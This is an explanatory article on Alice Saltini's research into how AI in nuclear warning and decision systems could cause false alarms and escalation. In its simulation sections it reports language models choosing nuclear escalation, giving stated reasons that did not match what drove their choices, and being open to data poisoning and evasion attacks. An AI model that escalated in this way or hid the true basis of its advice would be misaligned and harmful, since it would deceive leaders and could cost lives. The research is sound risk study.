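# Alice Saltini on generative AI, misperception and escalation risk in nuclear crises

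## Saltini's work and how nuclear warning and command operate

Alice Saltini is a policy researcher who studies what happens when states put artificial intelligence (AI) into the systems that detect a nuclear attack and help leaders decide how to respond. Saltini's central claim is that keeping a human in charge of the launch decision does not stop a launch based on false information. A president with sole authority to order a strike could formally have full control of the decision and still order one because a warning system reported missiles that do not exist.

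The claim is a response to a promise several governments have made. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States told the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would keep people involved in every action critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control that decision. Policy writers call the rule "human in the loop". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, accept that it rules out a machine that launches on its own, but argue that it does little to prevent other kinds of unintended launch. They write that the promise is "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also keep the risk of such a launch below a measured limit. Some nuclear-armed states have made no such promise, and there is no simple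 way to check whether a state is keeping one.

The promise's 2022 wording covers "informing" a decision as well as executing it, so it applies to steps before the final order. But it does not specify how much the person must be able to check, so an officer who reads a false display and passes it on counts as involved.

Other organisations have reached a similar view. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a security nonprofit in Washington, reported concern among its science advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

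### Career and main texts

Saltini took a master's degree in Russian studies and worked for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization before joining the European Leadership Network (ELN), a non-governmental network of past, present and future European leaders, as research coordinator and later policy fellow. Saltini then worked as AI-nuclear policy adviser at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. According to the ELN profile page *Alice Saltini*, Saltini is now senior research lead at the Rhode Island School of Design, a non-resident expert on AI at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and a research fellow at the University of Pisa. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's grant notice *Rhode Island School of Design* (2025) describes a 24-month project at the school to run immersive simulations of nuclear crises and study how different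 technologies change the decisions of people with varying experience. The notice does not name the project's staff.

Four texts contain most of Saltini's argument. In a 2023 commentary for the ELN, Saltini imagined a war over Taiwan in 2029 in which an American warning model reports a missile barrage that never happened, and called for a moratorium on neural networks in nuclear command. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), published that November, compared how China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States think about AI in nuclear command. It drew on commissioned literature reviews and two expert workshops, and the US State Department funded the research. The December 2024 article, written with Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center, proposed a numerical limit on the yearly chance of an accidental launch. *Assessing the implications of integrating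 AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025), a February 2025 policy brief, described four weaknesses of current models (unreliability, opacity, exposure to cyberattack and misalignment with human goals) and urged the European Union to lead talks on the subject.

Saltini has since spoken about AI and the NPT on a panel recorded in *The nuclear–AI nexus*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. According to Global Security Review, Saltini argues that a government that cannot tell how a rival's AI feeds into the rival's decisions may assume the worst and keep its own forces on alert, which hinders disarmament. Saltini wants states to use AI for verification and confidence-building, and not to shorten the path to war. The 2023 report described a security dilemma in which one state's adoption of AI pushes others to match or offset it. The later remarks emphasize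 the danger of not knowing how a rival uses AI, which exists regardless of how well any system works.

### The path of a warning

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, communication links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders. Every nuclear state has its own system and keeps most of it secret. The American system is the best documented, and a warning moves through it roughly as follows.

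Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within about a minute of launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. This is early warning, which in Saltini's account covers detection, warning and attack characterisation (judging what kind of attack it is). According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), rule-based programs identify the launch and trajectory and send the result to human operators, who must validate it.

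The operators and their commanders then compare the signal with whatever else they know, including satellite photographs of missile bases, submarine movements and the state of the political crisis. Combining many such sources into one picture is called intelligence fusion. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) give the example of Pathfinder, a system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to be held in separate systems, and no one at NORAD could see all of it together.

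If the attack looks real, commanders brief the leader, and decision-support systems summarise the situation, suggest courses of action and offer targeting options. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. The order then travels over protected and partly automated links to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who authenticate it and carry it out.

All of this has to happen while the missile is in flight. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast may take only 10 to 15. Detection, assessment and the call to the leader take up part of that time, so a president might have ten minutes or less to decide in an intercontinental attack, and almost no time in a submarine attack.

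The deadline applies only to a leader who wants to fire before the incoming warheads land, a posture called launch on warning. A state that trusts its weapons to survive an attack can wait. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, so a British prime minister could, in principle, wait out a doubtful warning and respond only after a real explosion. The danger Saltini describes is therefore greatest for states that keep the option of launching on warning, as the United States and Russia do. Saltini argues that a weaker state may also adopt this posture if AI-guided conventional weapons come to threaten its ability to retaliate, to avoid losing its arsenal on the ground.

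### The false alarm of 1983

The standard example of a person overruling a machine is Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Petrov had to pass a judgement up the chain of command, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, and the satellite system was too new to be trusted much. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

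Having a human in the loop worked on the night Petrov was on duty, and people cite him as proof of the safeguard, but he had a separate sensor to consult and a reason to doubt the machine. The operator in Saltini's Taiwan scenario has no time for a second check and no reason to doubt the model, which has not yet been wrong.

If Petrov had confirmed the alarm and Soviet leaders had fired, they would have acted on a misperception, a false belief about what an adversary is doing or intends. Such mistakes can lead to what writers on nuclear risk call accidental or inadvertent escalation, terms Saltini takes from a 2008 RAND Corporation study. Accidental escalation follows from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction, while inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose effect was not intended. For instance, a state might bomb a radar station to win a conventional battle. If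 the enemy relies on that radar to detect nuclear attack, it may conclude that a nuclear strike is about to begin.

A Soviet launch in 1983 would have been partly accidental and partly inadvertent, because a faulty satellite reading would have led to a deliberate order. Most of the cases that worry Saltini also combine the two, so the terms get mixed. Saltini and Pan call the event they want to limit an "accidental" launch in one place and an "inadvertent" one in another. The distinction still helps locate the error, which starts in the equipment in an accidental launch and in one side's misreading of the other's intentions in an inadvertent one.

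### Written rules and learned patterns

Saltini sharply distinguishes the automation that NC3 has contained since the Cold War from the AI of the past decade. The older programs apply rules that engineers wrote in advance, for example that a heat source of a certain strength on a certain track counts as a launch. The United States and the Soviet Union used such programs to plan the logistics of launch orders, to target and guide missiles, and to speed radar data to decision-makers, partly to give officials more time to deliberate. Both governments found that automated warning produced false alarms and that people had to verify its output. They generally thought automated command acceptable only if an attack had already incapacitated the decision-makers.

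Rule-based programs work well when inputs are predictable and badly when something happens that their programmers did not foresee. The same input always gives the same output, a property that Mishra and Reiner call determinism and that military planners prize. After a failure, engineers can look for the rule that caused it.

In deep learning, engineers supply examples instead of rules, and a training process adjusts the numerical weights that connect layers of artificial neurons until the network's outputs fit the examples. What the network has learned is spread over as many as trillions of numbers, so no one can simply read off why it gave a particular answer. Saltini discusses this opacity, or "black box" problem, throughout her work. A large language model (LLM) is a deep network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next fragment, called a token. When trained at sufficient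 scale, it can summarise, translate, plan and answer questions across many subjects. LLMs count as generative AI because they produce new content, whereas older networks mostly sorted data into categories.

In NC3, a network that classifies heat signals or satellite images would probably be used near the sensors, and an LLM in intelligence fusion and decision support, where it would turn reports into summaries or lists of options. Saltini uses "hallucination" for the confident errors of both.

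The line between old and new systems is less clear than Saltini's shorter texts suggest. The 1983 false alarm came from an older kind of automation, so neural networks are not the only source of false warnings, and Saltini acknowledges that risks differ widely even among deep-learning models. Mishra and Reiner instead classify AI by breadth. They describe the AI that states are now adding to NC3 as "narrow", meaning that it performs one bounded task, and this category includes both systems that follow written rules and systems that learn from data. A government could therefore truthfully say that its nuclear systems contain only narrow AI while running an opaque neural network on its satellite feeds.

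### What is public about AI in NC3 today

The clearest official statement comes from US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. In its 2025 posture statement to Congress, it said it would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop. Mishra and Reiner contrast this with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI directly, and they see integration gaining momentum. They list supporting uses, including monitoring, detection, translation, predicting equipment failures, and training operators. They describe missile warning itself as still rule-based.

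Much less is public about the other four states in Saltini's 2023 survey. Britain and France had committed to human control but said almost nothing officially about AI in their nuclear forces. Chinese analysts saw uses for AI in early warning and decision support but judged the technology immature. Russian experts described AI that already helps guard fixed and mobile sites, and some saw a possible role for it in transmitting launch orders semi-automatically. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, from 2026, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI tools into conventional and nuclear command systems.

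No government has published which algorithms its warning systems run or how much time an operator has to question a result, and outsiders cannot tell whether deep-learning models are already used at any stage between the sensors and the leader. In *AI and Nuclear Strategy Under Trump 2.0*, Saltini (2025) concedes that this secrecy makes much of the debate speculative. Her argument is therefore largely about what would happen if states put present-day models into these roles.

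AI used outside NC3 could also affect nuclear decisions. In the same article, Saltini lists deals from late 2024 that brought commercial AI into ordinary military work. Meta offered its language models to Lockheed Martin and other defence firms, and Palantir arranged for American defence and intelligence agencies to use Anthropic's Claude. Conventional and nuclear forces are entangled, and conventional intelligence informs nuclear decisions. A mistaken AI-written summary for a conventional commander could therefore shape a president's view of a crisis even if the nuclear warning system contained no language model.

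## How a model's error can look like an attack

Saltini's 2023 commentary opens with a scenario labelled "Taipei 2029". The United States and China have been fighting over Taiwan for months and have reached a stalemate, with heavy losses on both sides. For four years, American missile warning has depended on a deep-learning model trained on simulated data. The model has correctly detected every test launch so far. It now signals a barrage of JL-3s, China's submarine-launched missiles. An operator looks at the warning but has no time for further checks, and the United States launches a counterattack. There were no missiles, and nobody can establish what caused the false alarm, though some suspect that a routine submarine surfacing drill coincided with odd atmospheric conditions.

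The scenario is inadvertent escalation with an accidental cause, as a Soviet launch in 1983 would have been. Safeguards against unauthorised launch would not stop it, because the order to counterattack would be authorised. Messmer (2025) also describes the 1983 case as "inadvertent" in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House.

### How much an alarm is worth

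The model's perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds. It covers only real launches that the model caught, and a model that raised an alarm every day would have caught them too. False alarms, in which the model reports launches that did not happen, are the better test. Even four years without one would prove little, because a model with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day would have about a 23% chance of going that long without one.

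The value of an alarm also depends on how rare attacks are. The real figures are secret or unknown, but suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, or one attack every 27 years on average. Suppose also that the system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the days without one. Over a million days, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

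The chance that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the daily chance of attack, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matter.

| Illustrative case | Daily chance of attack | Detection rate | Daily false-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
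| Perfect detection | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 9% |
| A tenth of the false alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
| War | 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 91% |
| War in unfamiliar conditions | 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 50% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more reliable, while better detection makes almost no difference. The wartime case is awkward for Saltini's scenario, because an operator in a war between nuclear powers has good reason to believe an alarm. But war also produces smoke, jamming and unusual manoeuvres that may be missing from a model's training data. If those raise the false-alarm rate tenfold, an alarm is no more likely to be real than false.

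### Misread signals and invented facts

Saltini's 2025 policy brief describes four limitations, and unreliability is the one that produces the Taipei alarm. The brief's examples of hallucination are a chatbot that makes up a historical fact and a vision model that reports an object that isn't there. These errors have different causes and need different checks.

A model that classifies images or heat signals assigns one of the labels its designers fixed in advance, such as "missile" or "background". Its mistakes usually stem from a real signal, like the sunlight in 1983. Engineers can measure its error rate on examples whose true label they know. They can also raise the threshold for an alarm, but the model will then miss more real launches. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle will often expose the mistake. The opposite error can also occur, and Saltini gives the example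 of a model that misclassifies incoming missiles as a meteor.

An LLM builds text one token at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers, and it can add a detail that none of its sources contains. An LLM summarizing forty intelligence reports might write that a submarine has left port when no report mentions it. To catch the error, someone would have to check the sentence against the reports, which is the work the summary was meant to save. In intelligence fusion, the invented sentence could seem to confirm a false alarm from the sensors. In decision support, every option presented to a president could rest on it. Newer models that describe images in words can make both kinds of error.

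Saltini attributes hallucination to the statistical nature of the models rather than to a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, similarly describes some of the risks as inherent in machine learning. If that is right, better engineering can lower the error rate but not bring it to zero, so the important question is how high the rate is. Saltini's brief gives no figure, and no government has published one for a neural network that reads missile-warning data. Chatbot tests are a poor substitute because their results vary with the subject and with whether the model can look things up. Saltini's premise is plausible, but nobody outside government can say how large the problem is in 2026.

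Public evidence on consistency is better. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked every question five times. On questions about escalation in a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of those questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The researchers used a setting that lets outputs vary, which accounts for part of the inconsistency. Inconsistent advice is also a different fault from invented facts. Still, an adviser who asked such a model the same question twice could get very different answers. The most consistent model on these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

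### Training on attacks that never happened

No state has recorded a nuclear missile barrage, so developers cannot train a model on one. Saltini argues that developers would have to rely largely on synthetic data, and that flaws in this data would make both hallucination and tampering more dangerous. A model trained on simulated attacks learns the simulator's assumptions about missiles, weather and sensors. If developers test it on more output from the same simulator, it can score perfectly and still fail on a combination of conditions that the simulator never produced.

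The shortage is worse at some stages than at others. Satellites record hundreds of space launches and missile tests a year, so developers have a fair amount of real data on single launches, but none on a large nuclear salvo in the middle of a war. The shortage is worse for intelligence fusion and decision support, because the meaning of a submarine's departure depends on the politics of the moment. Messmer points out that nuclear crises are rare and that each depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. A model trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals.

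### Opacity and the price of transparency

Opacity removes one way of catching false alarms, though it does not cause them. The operator in the Taipei scenario sees the word "missiles" and cannot tell whether the model responded to exhaust heat or to some quirk of the background. In intelligence fusion, two indications that look separate may both come from one bad input. In decision support, a president may get a recommendation with no way to learn what it was based on.

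Saltini adds that no current technique can make a large model interpretable without some loss of performance. This is too strong. Performance can suffer when designers choose a simpler model whose workings people can follow. But the brief also applies the claim to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers reverse-engineer existing networks. Studying a network doesn't change its weights, so its performance stays the same. Performance does drop if engineers replace parts of the network with a simplified copy that people can read. For nuclear warning, the more serious limits are that the explanations cover only part of what a network does, and that an operator has minutes to use them.

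### Tampering and misalignment

Neural networks are also vulnerable to kinds of attack that older software is not. Saltini describes two broad methods. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and in evasion, an attacker shapes an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output. Either could lead a warning system to report a launch that hasn't happened or miss a real one. Tampering could also plant a false report in an intelligence summary or bias a decision-support model towards one kind of option. A rival government would usually have more reason to hide a launch than to fake one, since a fake attack risks real retaliation. A third party that wanted two enemies to fight would have more reason to fake one, and Saltini includes non-state actors among the possible attackers.

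A classifier that processes sensor data can be misaligned with human goals in a narrow sense. Its training determines how it weighs a missed attack against a false alarm, and a president might weigh them differently. Saltini is more concerned about models that recommend actions. The brief's example is a simulation in which a model moved towards nuclear war and generated the explanation "I just want to have peace in the world".

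### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran that simulation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight copies of the same model each governed a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

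GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4-Base in about 7%. Escalation often came in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict, and no model showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks.

Saltini cautions that the researchers tested the models "out of the box" and that developers could probably train them not to behave this way by default, although rare situations would remain hard to predict. However, four of the five models had already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that rewards answers people judge to be helpful and harmless. Only GPT-4-Base had not, and it accounted for most of the nuclear strikes. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that this training helps a great deal. All five models are now obsolete, so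 their exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. Across 21 games and 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

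Press accounts of the results are easy to misread because the paper reports the same figure, 95%, for two different things. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, in 95% of games, and the paper also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), has the signalling figure in its title and quotes Payne on tactical use further down.

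The figure for tactical nuclear use may be too high. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see, and counted any action at 450 or above as tactical use. Two of those actions, at 850 and 950, only threaten or prepare a strategic strike, so the count may include games in which no nuclear weapon went off. Claude reached 450 in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised that action to the top of the scale.

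GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. In games without a deadline, it crossed the 450 line 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with one, it crossed the line every time and won 75%. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the scenarios' effect. The result matters for nuclear warning because a model that looks restrained in a test without time pressure may not stay restrained under a deadline.

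One of Payne's scenarios resembles Saltini's. In it, the players receive intelligence, described as credible, that the opponent is preparing to strike first. In one game, Claude noted gaps in the intelligence and reasoned that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. In another, Gemini went to all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn because it judged that the time for pre-emption was running out.

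The players wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, which is also relevant to opacity. This reasoning often matched their behaviour. Claude, for instance, described a limit short of all-out war and never crossed it. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its position as getting worse and carried on with the same restraint. An operator can check a model's written reasons, but they do not prove what caused a choice.

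### Objections to the simulations

Payne's game rewards escalation. The side that escalates further gains territory, and threats of a strategic strike count in full only once someone has used a nuclear weapon. The first-strike scenario states that failing to act pre-emptively means certain destruction. A model that escalates under these rules may be playing well, so its choice is weak evidence of misalignment. The rules may also explain why no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. But they can't fully explain the results, since the three models behaved very differently under the same rules.

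In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay objects that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay supplied a model with military doctrine, historical cases and wargame findings, then tested it on concrete conflicts, including one over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons were still used, typically when one side was about to lose the regional conventional war. But the strikes were usually limited, and all-out war was not the most common result.

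Advising a leader is also different from playing one. Payne notes that no one proposes to let LLMs make nuclear decisions, and Saltini is concerned with models that inform the people who do. Jensen and colleagues tested a role closer to this by asking models to recommend a course of action. In crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actual nuclear use in under 2%. Recommendations of a threat or strike averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

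These figures are less dramatic than Payne's, but the test's five options did not include asking for more information, which is the advice the leaders in the Taipei scenario most needed. The test also did not compare the models with human experts. None of these simulations gave a model raw sensor data, so they are evidence about decision support, not early warning.

### How AI could reduce false alarms

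Saltini's brief lists possible benefits of AI in nuclear warning, including faster vetting of suspected launches before anyone alerts a leader, analysis of satellite images for signs of launch preparations, and better judgement of what kind of attack is under way. Saltini expects AI to be most useful in narrow tasks with backup systems and human oversight. Messmer argues that faster pattern recognition could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Most of that time would have to come from faster assessment, because detection is already fast.

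Whether adding an AI detector reduces false alarms depends on how engineers connect it. Suppose the starting case in the table gains an AI model with the same error rates as the existing system, and the two make mistakes independently. If both must agree before an alarm goes out, false alarms fall to about one day in a million, and an alarm is about 99% likely to be real. If either can raise an alarm alone, false alarms double and the chance that an alarm is real drops from 9% to about 5%. Planners who fear a surprise attack may still prefer the second arrangement because it misses only one attack in 10,000, compared with one in 50 when both must agree.

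Requiring two systems to agree doesn't help if they tend to fail together. Two networks trained on the same synthetic data could make the same mistake at the same moment, and so could two sensors whose signals pass through one fusion model. A missed attack is also most dangerous for states that rely on launch on warning. Saltini's standard is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. An AI model that can only veto an alarm comes closer to meeting this standard than one that can raise an alarm alone, provided that the state can survive a mistaken veto.

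## How people and governments misjudge what the machine tells them

Saltini argues that operators who place too much or too little trust in AI can skew decisions "even in the absence of AI failures". A warning system can work as designed and still sometimes be wrong, and when attacks are very rare, most alarms from even an accurate detector are false. An officer who treats such an alarm as near-certain evidence of an attack is making a mistake that can contribute to a disastrous decision, even though the system has not malfunctioned.

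### Automation bias, the trust gap and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It includes both acting on a wrong output and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, give the example of two accidents in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft and killed three people. Errors in the automated tracking and identification systems contributed to the accidents, as did an established practice of leaving the Patriot on its automatic settings.

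The opposite error is the trust gap, also called algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. The crew was also fighting Iranian gunboats and feared an air attack, so expectation may explain the error as well as distrust does.

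Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. In the early 1980s the KGB, which feared an American first strike, told its officers abroad to report signs of war preparations, such as lights burning late in government offices. Some officers who did not believe an attack was coming reported the signs anyway, which fed Moscow's fear. An AI system that searches thousands of sources for signs of attack could feed such fears much faster.

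### The European Leadership Network's exercises

For Saltini's 2023 report, the ELN ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. Experts from all five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT attended the workshop, including analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies. The exercises explored how a crisis might escalate or calm down when one side believes its adversary has put AI into its NC3 or is using AI-enhanced tools.

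In Saltini's account, AI added so much data that leaders might fall back on simpler inputs, and many participants chose traditional systems over AI for early warning and data analysis. Trust in AI's advice seemed to depend on whether it matched what a person already believed, so someone inclined to escalate would find aggressive advice easier to accept. Younger participants tended to trust AI outputs more. Often, people could tell whether an AI system was reliable only after the crisis had passed, so participants asked for reasoning they could understand and strong human supervision. They also wanted separate early-warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data.

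These observations suggest that younger participants trusted the AI too much and many others trusted it too little. Saltini's report does not give the number of participants or count their choices, and no comparison group faced the same crisis without AI. The age difference could come from a handful of people, or from differences in rank or profession. A preference for traditional systems also doesn't prove a trust gap unless the AI deserved more trust than it got. Given what Saltini writes about the unreliability of current models, the participants who avoided them may have been right to do so.

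Saltini suggests that familiarity with technology might explain the age difference. Horowitz and Kahn tested the effect of familiarity by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

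Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to both errors. This counts against a simple link between youth and overtrust, and the researchers think military education may have helped. But the cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and they took the test in May 2025, nearly two years or more after the public did. Many more people had used chatbots by then, so military education may not fully explain the difference.

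### An experiment modelled on Petrov

Identifying an aircraft in a survey is very different from deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way. A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis came closer to that decision by putting 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each participant went through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. They saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

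One group worked without AI. The other two also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though the researcher had written them. One of these groups saw reliable assessments throughout the first four crises, while the other saw one obvious failure. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI assessment gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

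| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI with one earlier failure | 9.1% |
| AI with no earlier failure | 31.4% |

The AI based its assessment only on the same 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves. The result resembles the Taipei scenario, in which the operator trusts a model because it has never been wrong. It also fits earlier research that Kahn and colleagues describe, in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. A single visible failure brought the launch rate back to the level of the group without AI, which suggests that showing operators such a failure could be a simple way to train them.

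However, the numbers are small. The percentages correspond to 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested the effect. No group received the same bad advice from a human expert, so some participants may have been deferring as they would to any adviser, not specifically to a machine. Real operators would be more careful with real stakes, but they would also face more stress and might have years of good experience with the system instead of four crises.

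The researcher also ran the experiment 60 times with language models in place of people, ten times for each combination of model and group. With no AI advice, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from an AI that had not failed before, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice and wrote that the indicators looked dangerous. Both models are obsolete, but the experiment shows why a second AI is a poor check on the first if it can see the first one's answer.

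### Would a leader defer to a machine?

No presidents took part in these experiments, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders would neither hand a nuclear decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgement, because elected leaders are too confident in themselves and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share such power. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weaker evidence, since a secret project would not appear in published requests.

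It is plausible that leaders would never ask a chatbot whether to launch, but they may still get briefings that staff built from AI summaries. In an article for the Arms Control Association, the retired American general Jack Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI is shaping their picture of events. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

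This reply assumes that people lower down will let errors through. The West Point results give some reason to doubt that trained officers would defer to AI as readily as the public does. But even unbiased staff can pass on errors if there are too few of them to check the work. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps find and identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps needed twenty people, too few to recheck by hand all the work that the older cell did with more than two thousand.

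The number of checks also matters less than whether they are independent. Suppose three officers review a false report, and each has an even chance of catching the error. If each goes back to the original data, the report gets past all three one time in eight. If the second and third see only the summary that the first approved, they have nothing new to check, and the report gets through half the time.

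Self-confidence does little to protect a leader from this kind of error. A president who already suspects an attack will find it easy to accept a briefing that confirms the suspicion, and can do so without feeling that they are obeying a machine. The AI Frontiers article accepts much of this, and warns that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. It mostly objects to stories in which AI makes the launch decision, which Saltini does not regard as the main danger either.

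### Who gets the minutes that AI saves

Governments often justify AI in warning systems by its speed. Whether that speed helps depends on how they use the time it saves. The time budgets below are invented, for a leader who wants to keep the option of launching on warning.

| Stage | No AI (minutes) | AI, same deadline (minutes) | AI, shorter deadline (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
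| Computer analysis | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Checks by staff | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Reaching and briefing the leader | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Leader's deliberation | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 15 |

If the deadline stays the same, the leader gets all three minutes that AI saves on analysis. When the deadline is shortened, those three minutes barely offset the fifteen lost. Staff then have one minute, enough to read and approve a result but not to check it. A human is still in the loop, but the review is nominal. Saltini describes operators in this position as passive observers of AI decisions.

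New weapons can shorten the deadline for a decision, but faster analysis does not by itself, because the missile's flight time stays the same. AI Frontiers points to boost-glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and could cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. Satellites can still detect the rocket that launches such a weapon, so ground radar mainly loses time to confirm the attack. Radar gave Petrov a reason to doubt the satellite warning.

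The pace of a war can also shorten the time leaders have to decide. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reports that senior officers from Pakistan, the Netherlands and China warned at a 2026 defence summit in Singapore that AI is speeding up battlefield decisions beyond what people can evaluate. Conventional fighting has no fixed flight time to set a minimum for decision time, so each side can keep going faster to stay ahead of the other. If leaders carry that pace into a nuclear crisis, they lose the chance to drop their first ideas. In the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders considered many of the most dangerous options in the first days and later set them aside.

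Checking an AI's reasoning takes time. Players in a Taiwan war game hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 delayed decisions while they examined the reasons behind AI recommendations. Such a delay may be helpful in a crisis that lasts for days, but a leader with ten minutes left may have to choose between understanding the advice and keeping the option to launch.

### Invented crises in training and planning

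Saltini sees one possible use for hallucinations, in training and war games. Strange and unpredictable situations could make personnel more versatile, even if the situations are not always realistic. Keay, in the commentary for RUSI, similarly expects AI to help people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining.

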